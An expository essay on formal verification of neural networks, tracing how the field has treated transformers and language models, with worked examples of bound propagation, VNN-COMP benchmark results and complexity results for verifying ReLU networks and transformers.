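# Whether formal verification was right to turn away from the internals of language models

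## What it means to verify a neural network, and what is in dispute

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The field grew out of work on proving computer programs correct, and it began with small networks. Its oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, concerns an aircraft controller that takes five measurements and recommends one of five actions. The language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are many thousands of times larger, and researchers disagree about whether to try to prove things about them by analyzing their internals. Some hold that this is hopeless at any useful scale, and that it is better to prove things about ordinary code and small controllers, or to prove statistical bounds on failure. Their critics answer that this approach provides no formal assurance about what the most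 capable AI systems will do.

### Networks, tokens and language models

A neural network is a function built out of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by fixed numbers (the weights), adds further fixed numbers (the biases), and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. Verification research mostly uses ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is the part of a layer that computes one of its outputs, using its own weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The rule that the finished network follows is not written down anywhere in a form a person could read.

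*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows that even a network with nine weights can be hard to read. It compares two networks with the same shape: two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, 0 or −1, and a line of algebra confirms that it returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it appears to approximate the maximum, but it takes some work to establish how closely, or whether the pattern holds everywhere.

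A language model is a neural network that works on text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In one forward pass, the model takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until a special end token appears. Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and then a smaller, ordinary neural network processes each token separately. The model's internals are its weights and the intermediate values it computes, but not the probabilities or text it outputs.

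### Specifications, proofs and tests

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the reasoning behind the field in a few words: neural networks are programs, so decades of techniques for proving properties of programs might carry over to them. What carries over first is the form of the question. A specification has two parts, which Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, call the precondition and the postcondition. The precondition P picks out the inputs under consideration, and the postcondition Q describes acceptable outputs. For a network f, the verifier has to decide whether

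for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

One of the nine properties that engineers wrote for the aircraft controller is a good example of this form. If an intruding aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards the controller's own aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The precondition is a set of ranges for the five measurements, and the postcondition rules out one of the five pieces of advice.

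Most tasks that people give to neural networks do not come with anything so crisp. Bollig's example is a classifier that should recognise dogs. A precise definition of which pictures show a dog would be extraordinarily hard to write, and anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore turned to properties that they could state without defining the task, above all local robustness, the property that small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write a numerical version of it around a chosen input x₀ as

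for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ,

where ε and δ are small constants and ‖·‖ measures distance. The formula is exact, but it covers only the neighbourhood of x₀, and it would hold just as well for a network that is consistently wrong there. Singh and colleagues accordingly start from inputs that the network already classifies correctly.

A test runs the network on finitely many inputs and checks the results. If the precondition allows any number within a range, there are infinitely many inputs, and testing cannot cover them all. Prompts of a fixed length are finite in number but still too many to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that a sound verifier that can only query the model and read its answers must, in the worst case, make a number of queries proportional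 to the number of inputs. A proof avoids this by using the function's structure to cover a whole region of inputs with one argument.

A successful proof produces a certificate, which is a proved statement about a system together with the assumptions it rests on. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifiers commonly assume a network computes exactly, with real numbers, while the running network uses rounded floating-point numbers. The theorem then applies to an idealised copy of the network, and someone has to show separately that it also holds for the deployed one.

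A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property it is asked about, either with a proof or with a counterexample, meaning a concrete input that breaks the property. Even a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, so useful verifiers are also designed to give that answer as rarely as is practical. According to Singh and colleagues, the leading verifiers are incomplete in general because the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every property of every kind of network. Among incomplete verifiers, the more precise ones also need more computation.

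### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with one input x, which may be anything from −1 to 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For positive x, only the left-hand neuron is active and y = x, while for negative x, only the right-hand one is active and y = −x. So y is the absolute value of x, and its true range is [0, 1]. If the specification requires the output to be at most 1.5, the network satisfies it.

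The simplest kind of verifier pushes intervals through the network, without using the fact that the formula is an absolute value. The input x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. The negated input −x also lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1]. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 2]. Since 2 exceeds 1.5, the verifier has to return "unknown". The interval is correct, because it contains every possible output. But an output of 2 would require x to be 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other, and interval arithmetic does not track the fact that both neurons receive the same x.

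This procedure is an instance of bound propagation, which pushes a set of inputs through a network layer by layer to enclose the possible outputs. The method is sound because the enclosure always includes every possible output, but it is incomplete because the enclosure is often too large.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x lies in [0, 1], then −x lies in [−1, 0], so ReLU(−x) is 0 and the output lies in [0, 1]. If x lies in [−1, 0], then ReLU(x) is 0 and the output again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every input and the output never exceeds 1 in either, so the property holds. Branch and bound is the method of splitting a verification problem into cases and bounding each until all are settled. If the specification had required an output of at most 0.9, the bound for x in [0, 1] would not have settled that case, and trying x = 1 would have produced a counterexample.

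In a ReLU network, the natural choice is to split on a neuron whose input could have either sign. Fixing the sign makes the neuron linear, since it then either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, the whole problem is linear and a solver can handle it exactly. This is how branch and bound can turn an incomplete verifier into a complete one, but the number of cases can double with each neuron that needs splitting.

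The other remedy is to replace intervals with bounds written in terms of the shared input. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the two lines are added, x cancels and leaves 1, so the sum is never more than 1. This proves the property without splitting. Singh and colleagues work through a larger case, with two inputs and two output classes, in which each input may move by 0.3 and one class must always score higher than the other. Intervals put the winning score between 0.6 and 2.3 and the losing score between −1.3 and 1.6. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the winning score is always higher. A method that tracks shared dependencies proves that it is always higher by at least 0.11. When the inputs may move by only 0.15, intervals are enough.

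The straight lines are exact only at the ends of the range, and in a deep network the slack from one layer feeds into the next. So whether a true property gets proved depends on the verifier, the size of the input set and the weights, as well as the number of neurons. Much of the work on verifiers since the first benchmarks has gone into tightening the bounds and choosing the splits well.

### Three things that go by the name of verifying a model

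The methods above analyse a network's weights to prove something about its input-output behaviour. This is the classical sense of "verification", and VNN-COMP, the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has measured it since 2020. The theorem mentions only inputs and outputs, but the proof uses the internals, because the verifier has to bound the outputs of every layer to reach a conclusion about the last one.

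Other theorems are about the internals themselves. People who study the mechanisms inside language models often replace part of a model with a more readable stand-in and draw their conclusions from that. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask how much the stand-in can differ from the part it replaces when someone rewords the input. For individual layers of GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, they compute a proved upper limit δ on the difference, valid for every point in a set of internal values that they build around a sentence and its rewordings. An auditor can use such a result to decide whether to trust a reading of one layer. It does not yet establish anything about what the model will write, and Ladner and Althoff state that the verifiers they use do not scale to the full model. Claims of this kind also do not fit the field's usual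 tools, because VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, cannot express properties of hidden neurons, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out.

These two senses overlap somewhat. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves lower bounds on how accurately one-layer toy transformers pick the largest number from a list. This is a claim about input and output, but the proofs are shorter when they use an explanation of the model's mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations, since a faithful one gives a tighter bound with less computation.

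Researchers can also bound a model's outputs without analysing its weights. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, fix one prompt and a program that judges whether a finished response is acceptable. They then explore the tree of possible responses, always extending the most likely unfinished branch, and add up the probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that finished responses with 0.90 of the total probability have passed the check, responses with 0.04 have failed, and 0.06 remains unexplored. The chance of an acceptable response to this prompt is then between 0.90 and 0.96. These bounds are proven rather than estimated, and they hold whenever the search stops. The method has to run the model, but it doesn't have to bound the behaviour of any layer. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also works on the text-generation process, checking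 properties that unfold over several tokens. It observes that most methods for verifying networks depend on the network's architecture and size.

Bounds of this kind more often come from sampling. An evaluator draws inputs from a stated distribution, counts failures, and obtains a statistical guarantee, which bounds the failure rate with stated confidence for inputs from that distribution. Wadhwa and colleagues combine exact bounds for each prompt with a confidence interval across prompts. Neither version covers every prompt a user might type.

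Some of the disagreement comes from confusing these senses. People who say that nobody can verify a large language model usually mean verification in the classical sense, while those who reply that it has already been done usually mean one of the others.

### The two theses

Realism is the view that useful proofs about the internals of large models are infeasible, and that proofs about other targets improve safety more for the same effort.

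The clearest statement that language models are out of reach of formal verification is a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and was giving personal views. Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", and argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle, and that a proof that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers will be irrelevant to the system that actually runs. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) likewise states that all existing verifiers remain tractable only for relatively small networks. Wadhwa and colleagues report that researchers generally consider sound verification of language models infeasible, partly because of the models' scale, though they go on to present a verifier of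 their own. These statements are mostly about present tools. The claim that language models are out of reach also needs an argument that the tools will not improve enough to matter.

The part about better targets appears more often as a choice of project than as a stated doctrine. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* puts a small module that a verifier can handle next to a large pretrained model that it cannot. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) makes the case for code. A language model may propose a proof that a program is correct, and nobody has to trust the model, since a proof checker will reject the proof if it is wrong. (The checker will not notice if the specification is wrong.)

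Hatfield-Dodds, however, endorses only some of this, broadly favouring the use of AI to build formally verified software but denying that it can substitute for work on AI safety. The reason given in the talk is that machine learning will continue to outperform explicit software at the things it does best, so somebody will have to deal with the risks of the machine learning that remains in use. Realism in its full form is therefore a reconstruction that combines a common view about feasibility with a common pattern of research, and none of the works named here defends the whole of it.

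Abandonment is the thesis that verifying those other targets gives no formal assurance about the model's own behaviour, and that the verification field could have done more to provide that assurance.

This too is partly a reconstruction. The closest published complaint from inside the field comes from Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in an October 2025 workshop paper, *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, under the heading "Verified Models Are Not Real Models". They contrast the competition's benchmark networks, which have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, with language models that can have hundreds of billions, and they call for verification of more realistic systems even if it takes a lot of computation. They describe a shortfall but do not accuse anyone of abandoning the problem. Johnson (2025), in *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?*, asks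 from a similar position whether a decade of progress has been useful.

The demand for assurance about the most capable systems comes largely from elsewhere. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that an AI system should have a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier derives from a model of the world and a safety specification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark goes further and argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling drugs without such bounds already is. His method applies the proof to ordinary code instead of the network's weights. An automated procedure analyzes a trained network and writes out the algorithm it has learned as code, which a verification tool then proves correct. His example was a network that adds numbers.

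The two theses could both be partly true. Verifying a flight controller or a compiler can be an excellent use of effort, even though it doesn't show what a language model will do when asked for help with a crime. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds comes close to holding both positions, treating the weights as beyond proof and insisting that verified tools still leave some risk. Hatfield-Dodds also gives a reason to expect that risk to grow, which is that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by asking it in a loop which action would be best.

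The two do disagree about what was "out of reach" and whether the field "could have done more". If no useful proof about a large model's internals was ever possible, the field had nothing to abandon. But a useful proof could be anything from a bound on one layer to a guarantee about everything a model might write, and the answer may well depend on which is meant. There are also options besides verifying today's models and leaving them alone. In the discussion of Andrew Dickson's sceptical essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, one reader objected that engineers do not need to verify software in general, because they can design their systems so that verification is possible. The same reader thought the proposals Dickson was attacking were wildly unrealistic.

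## What the verification field has worked on since language models arrived

To say that the verification field turned away from language models implies that it once worked on them. The field here means the loose community of researchers who build verifiers for neural networks and compare them at VNN-COMP. Their papers and competition entries are a fairly good record of what they worked on, and of whether that ever included language models.

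### Transformers before ChatGPT

Verification researchers took up transformers early, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first algorithm for proving that a transformer is robust to small changes in its input. Most earlier verifiers could handle only simpler architectures, and attention layers posed two new difficulties. An attention layer multiplies together values that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Attention also moves information between tokens, so a small change to one word can affect the model's values for every other word. The new algorithm gave much tighter bounds than plain interval arithmetic. Shi and colleagues applied it to sentiment analysis, in which a model labels the attitude a text expresses.

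A year later, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, enclosed the possible values in zonotopes, geometric shapes that record some of the dependencies between values. They certified input regions with a radius 28 times larger, on average, than the previous best. They also proved robustness on long sequences to replacing any or all words with synonyms. Checking the combinations one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

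Both methods still lost precision in the softmax, the step in attention that turns a list of scores into positive weights adding up to 1. With two scores a and b, the first weight is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). If each score can be anything from −1 to 1, this weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. But a verifier that bounds the numerator and the denominator separately doesn't account for a appearing in both, so it gives a range of about 0.07 to 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. The early transformer verifiers broke the softmax into simpler functions and bounded each one separately, and the resulting error built up from one attention layer to the next.

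Researchers have been tightening these bounds ever since. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests its bounds on three small networks that read handwritten digits and on a transformer that labels film reviews as positive or negative. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) continue this line of work. The last considers only encoders, because people use them for classification. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), recent work on verifying transformers has concentrated on robustness to adversarial changes in the input rather than on guarantees about rare failures.

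Some researchers began working on verifying transformers before the chatbot boom and have continued since. But the early papers proved properties only of models that classify text, not models that generate it.

### What the competition verifies

VNN-COMP shows more directly what the field as a whole considers worth verifying. On the competition's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, the organisers trace it to a 2019 workshop. Each benchmark is a set of related problems, and each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Under the scoring rules that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong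 answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

The teams that enter tools vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the teams choose it, and the extended track if at least one does. The table compares the 2026 edition with the 2025 edition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

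| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked tools | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks (regular + extended) | 16 + 9 | 24 + 6 |
| Largest network with a listed size | 138 million parameters | 138 million parameters |
| Vision transformers in the ViT benchmark | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters |
| Sentence classifier in the safeNLP benchmark | about 4,000 parameters | about 4,000 parameters |
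| Winner, regular track | α,β-CROWN, 1566.9 of 1600 | α,β-CROWN, 2344.0 of 2400 |
| Second place, regular track | NeuralSAT, 1430.2 | Vibecheck, 2278.6 |

The scores rose mainly because the regular track had more benchmarks. The competition grew a good deal in a year, but the listed networks did not. All 25 benchmarks from 2025 returned, some of them revised, and seven moved from the extended track to the regular one. Those seven include the vision transformers and the largest network, so at least half of the voters now wanted these harder cases to count. Only five benchmarks were new. Judging by their names, one is about adaptive cruise control and two are variations on ACAS Xu, the old aircraft benchmark. Another consists of image classifiers.

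The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, a well-studied image classifier that Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed for the 2022 edition to push the tools towards larger networks. Its specifications allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters, so parameter count alone would not exclude every language model. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty, since one family of networks in the competition reaches 67 million parameters but has only two inputs.

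The vision transformers are tiny by comparison. The α,β-CROWN team proposed them to encourage work on transformers, and gave them only two or three layers and three attention heads because larger ones would have been too hard to verify. It also replaced the usual normalisation step with another kind. The two models sort images into ten categories and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The benchmark tests only whether their answers stay the same when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255.

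One of the benchmarks that the organisers describe, safeNLP, involves language. Its proposers worried that chatbots might give harmful medical advice or fail to disclose that the user is talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. A small network with 128 hidden neurons then sorts those lists into two classes, and entrants in the competition verify only this second network. The proposers suggest that such a network could screen inputs before they reach a larger system, which would be useful but would leave the larger system unverified.

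None of the benchmarks described in 2026 contains a generative language model. The closest is a set of generative image networks with up to 68 million parameters, which draw a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. The organisers had not yet received descriptions of seven of the 30 benchmarks, but the name or a table entry makes the subject clear for all but one. They list that one, "smart_turn_multimodal_2026", as a single network with 50 specifications and don't give its size or purpose.

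The competition's rules explain part of this. Teams could choose among three types of rented machine, and the largest graphics processor had 24 gigabytes of memory. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would need 200 gigabytes to store its weights. But a small language model would fit. Every benchmark on the ballot received at least one vote in both years, so the teams did not vote a language model out. It seems nobody proposed one, or at least not in a form that reached the ballot.

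Researchers can also still find several years' worth of hard verification problems in classifiers of small images, without turning to language models. For one of the new benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained such classifiers with a method that makes them easier to certify. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for six of them, allowing 1,000 seconds per problem. It failed to settle 2,994 problems, and for one network it failed on 14%.

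### A verifier written by a language model

Language models did feature prominently as programmers in the 2026 competition. Doug Wehbe and Bak entered Vibecheck, a verifier they built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It came second in both tracks. On the regular track it scored 2278.6 points to the winner's 2344.0. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 1813.6. Vibecheck settled 3,108 of the 3,373 regular problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN.

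The result is good evidence of how much work it takes to implement known methods. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, an exact solver and several other techniques that researchers had already published. Its creators claim novelty only for its way of running branch and bound on a graphics processor, and they qualify that claim with a "maybe". α,β-CROWN, by contrast, grew out of a series of research papers, and its team lists seven methods it builds on. An AI model could draw on all of that work. It also had expert supervision from Bak, who is one of the competition's general chairs and the author of an established verifier, nnenum. That older tool came eleventh in 2026 with 489.3 points, although it ran without a graphics processor and entered only about half of the benchmarks.

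Second place is more impressive if the problems were hard. Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting into cases. This approach was enough to settle 1,551 of the regular problems, or 46%, about two thirds of them by finding a counterexample. But Vibecheck settled twice as many problems, including 1,947 proofs to SuperSimple's 544.

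A verifier that nobody wrote by hand also raises the question of whether its proofs are right. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, one from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, an early-stage tool with a last-minute bug. Vibecheck's record is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because nobody knows the correct answer to most of the problems in advance, and a false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks have known answers or hidden counterexamples to catch such errors, and Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to test soundness more rigorously. In the longer term, they would like verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it much less important who or what wrote the verifier.

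Extending a verifier to a new architecture takes a lot of programming, since someone has to supply bounds for each new operation and make them fast to compute. If an expert with a coding agent can now build a near-winning verifier in two months, a shortage of programmers is a much weaker excuse for not supporting an architecture than it was in 2021. But the mathematical obstacles remain. Branch and bound can still produce far too many cases to check, and someone still has to decide what to prove about a chatbot.

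### What its leading members say the field is for

Leading members of the field mostly describe original aims that did not include language models, which suggests that the field did not set out to verify them and then give up. Cordeiro and colleagues, a group of eleven that includes developers of several verifiers and four organisers of the 2026 competition, recall that the subject began with neural networks that control autonomous systems. Researchers later extended it to properties such as robustness.

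They complain that the field has put efficient algorithms first and neglected nearly everything around those algorithms. They want a single language in which an engineer can state a property once and use it both to train a network and to verify it. They also want proofs that connect to the rest of a system. A larger program has to translate a real situation into numbers for the network and the network's output into a decision, and a proof about the network alone covers neither translation. The goal is to make small verified networks useful, which would make sense even if language models did not exist.

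Daggitt, one of the co-authors, gives a similar account of the field's progress in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (2025). Daggitt says the past decade produced impressive algorithms for "small-to-medium-sized neural networks", and that the next step, proving that neural agents behave correctly in complex environments, has been harder in practice than people expected. In the slides for the talk, hosted by the Topos Institute (2025), Daggitt also argues that nobody should try to prove properties of a network in an interactive theorem prover, a program in which a person builds a proof step by step, because neural networks are massive and have no parts that mean anything on their own. Both points apply more strongly to language models, but Daggitt makes them about neural networks in general, as a reason to leave that part of the proof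 to other tools.

Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University, another of the co-authors and a general chair of the competition, is the most openly self-critical. In the abstract of the 2025 paper on whether neural network verification is useful, Johnson counts larger networks, more kinds of task and case studies "from autonomy to medicine" as progress, and promises to say where the field is useful and where it is not. The question includes the applications the field chose for itself.

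An earlier interview, *Let's Talk AI with Taylor T. Johnson*, helps to explain those choices. Johnson and Steffen discuss how Johnson came to neural networks from cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars, aircraft and medical devices that run on embedded computers. Johnson's stated mission is to help make AI safe and trustworthy, especially in such systems. They also discuss language models as transformative tools, comparable to phones or the internet, which Johnson did not expect to lead to a dystopia. Someone with that view has little reason to drop work on aircraft for work on chatbots. The view may also be outdated, since Johnson then placed AI between 1 and 3 on a ten-point scale of generality and expected it to reach perhaps 5 over the next decade.

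The competition's official motivation has changed little. The 2025 and 2026 reports both open with recommendation systems, computer vision and autonomous driving, and say that guarantees are essential in robotics, cybersecurity and other safety-critical areas. But there are signs of wider interest. At a session for newcomers in January 2026, VNN-COMP's organisers gave robots as a reason to care about verification and mentioned vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and choose a robot's movements. If the field does take up language models on a large scale, it may well do so through work on robots.

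### Who has moved, and why

Some people from the field have already moved towards language models, and most have kept their old projects. Huan Zhang, a co-author of the first transformer verifier in 2020, now co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, whose tool supports transformers and whose members proposed the vision transformer benchmark. Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff develop CORA, a tool that can verify a neural controller together with the machine it controls. In 2026 they also published the bounds on individual layers of GPT-2 described earlier. In September 2026 the NeuralSAT team published *ZonoGPT*, which, according to its title, works towards enclosing the internal values of large GPT models.

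Others still aim to give guarantees but no longer analyse every layer. Johnson's own group has added a statistical method, based on sampled outputs, to its verifier NNV. The group explains in its competition report that the method can scale better to larger networks and inputs, although its guarantees are only probabilistic. Wadhwa and colleagues likewise calculate bounds from a language model's output probabilities without analysing its layers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* is motivated by a more specific problem. Existing methods for estimating rare failures don't guarantee their own accuracy, so they are a poor basis for certifying a model in high-stakes use.

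Some people within the field also argue that it should go further. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying whole systems built on language models, cites a 2025 workshop paper by Gagandeep Singh and Deepika Chawla whose title calls formal methods "the Principled Foundation of Safe AI". Singh helped develop several of the early methods for certifying neural networks.

Max Tegmark, who is not among the competition's organisers or tool developers, makes a clear case for moving verification from networks to code. He argues in *Provably Safe AI* that people should stop assuming they will deploy powerful neural networks directly, and his group is helping to verify the messaging app Signal instead. The group has deliberately chosen to leave the network unverified and verify code, but it is hard to call this a retreat because its researchers were never part of the effort to verify networks.

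### Retreat, absence or division

There is little sign that the field retreated. Vision transformers moved up to the regular track in 2026, and new papers on verifying attention appeared in the same year. If the field had retreated, organisers would have dropped benchmarks with attention layers, or teams would have removed support for transformers from their tools. None of the researchers discussed here says they work on something else because an attempt on language models failed. The closest thing to a withdrawal is the turn to statistical guarantees, which the NNV team added to its older methods.

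The verification field started with controllers, then moved on to image classifiers and small text classifiers. As a whole, it has not taken up generative language models, and its main competition has still not included a model described as a language model. Since about 2025, several established teams have worked on language models alongside the older problems, but most of the shared benchmarks and nearly all of the shared tools are still for the older problems.

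The critics therefore cannot point to a capability that the field once had and gave up. They can still argue that the field should have taken on language models sooner, with more people and larger benchmarks, but that argument holds only if there was something useful to prove and a realistic way to prove it.

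## Four meanings of "intractable"

Whether the field could have done more about language models depends on what obstacles it faced. "Intractable" can mean that the problem is hard in the worst case, that the computed bounds are too loose to prove anything, that the verifier needs too much memory and time, or that a language model has too many possible inputs. Theorems support the claims about worst cases and the number of inputs, while the claims about loose bounds, memory and time rest on experience with particular tools. A separate problem affects easy and hard proofs alike, because most proofs assume the network computes with exact real numbers, which deployed networks don't do.

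### Hard in the worst case

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve every instance of it in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. The class NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one may take very long. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

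Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input in one given region that produces an output in another. For a verifier, such an input is a counterexample. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, because one can simply run the network on it. To show that finding one is hard, Katz and colleagues turned a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not c" as 1 − c, and it needs only one ReLU for the clause:

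clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If at least one of the three terms is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause is 1, and if all three are 0, the clause is 0. The last layer adds up the values of the n clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the sum can reach n. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The inputs of a network can be any numbers from 0 to 1, so the construction also has to exclude everything in between. Katz and colleagues try to do this with the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a very small ε, but it equals 0 at x = 0.5, and their constraint allows 0. The error is easy to fix by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0. Between 0 and 1, this expression is the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

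Proving that a property holds means ruling out every counterexample, so the problem belongs to co-NP, the counterpart of NP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding several versions of robustness is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, asked how narrow a network has to be before verification becomes easy. The problem is still NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons in each layer, provided that there can be many layers. The proof encodes a list of true-or-false choices in the base-4 digits of one number, using 1 for true and 3 for false. Leaving out the digit 2 creates a gap between the two values, which is necessary because a ReLU network computes a continuous function and can't jump from one answer to another at a single point. Verification takes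 polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and the question is open for two or three.

Bournez and colleagues also show that approximating a network's smallest output to within a certain constant is NP-hard. Bounding that output is much of what incomplete verifiers do. Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no fast verifier can give tight bounds for every network.

The results look considerably worse for transformers. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a given encoder, a transformer that reads text without generating any, accepts any text at all. This problem is undecidable for an idealised encoder whose attention layers use only the highest-scoring tokens, but it becomes decidable if the length of the text is limited. Encoders on real hardware compute with a fixed number of bits, and for these the difficulty depends on how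 the encoder represents the positions of tokens. If the representation repeats periodically, the problem is in NEXPTIME, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check. If it doesn't repeat, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a stronger result for a similar kind of simplified transformer. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text, or whether two accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require an exponential amount of memory. Under standard assumptions, the time needed is doubly exponential. These problems are so hard because a transformer can count from 0 to 2 to the power of 2ᴺ, where N measures the transformer's size. The shortest text it accepts can be roughly that long, which for N = 10 is a number with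 309 digits.

No deployed model accepts texts that long, because each has a context window, a maximum number of tokens that it can take in. To show that a prompt within the window breaks a property, someone can run the model on it and check the response. If that check is easy, the search for a bad prompt is in NP, like the search for a counterexample in a ReLU network. The search may still be very hard, but the most alarming results about transformers depend on inputs longer than the window.

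NP-complete problems are also often manageable in practice, because naturally occurring instances tend to have structure that a solver can exploit. Katz and colleagues made this point in the same paper as their hardness proof. They verified properties of the 45 networks in an early version of the ACAS Xu aircraft controller, each with 300 ReLUs. Trying every combination of signs would have meant about 10⁹⁰ cases, but the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. In Kaulen's experiment, α,β-CROWN settled about 95% of the problems, although the networks had been trained to be easier to certify. Sälzer and colleagues likewise say their results do not rule out incomplete methods.

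The theorems rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network. They do not explain why researchers can verify an aircraft controller but not a language model, because tiny networks can be worst cases too. Anyone who claims that only the language model can't be verified needs a different argument.

### Bounds that are too loose

Incomplete verifiers avoid the exponential search, but they often fail because their enclosures are too large. In transformers, softmax is one source of this looseness, and the enclosures of the scores that enter it are usually loose already.

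To compute an attention score, the layer derives a list of numbers q from one token and a list k from another. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the list's length. Both factors in each product depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound a product of two unknowns. For a single pair of entries, the surface z = qk is saddle-shaped, and no plane stays close to it everywhere.

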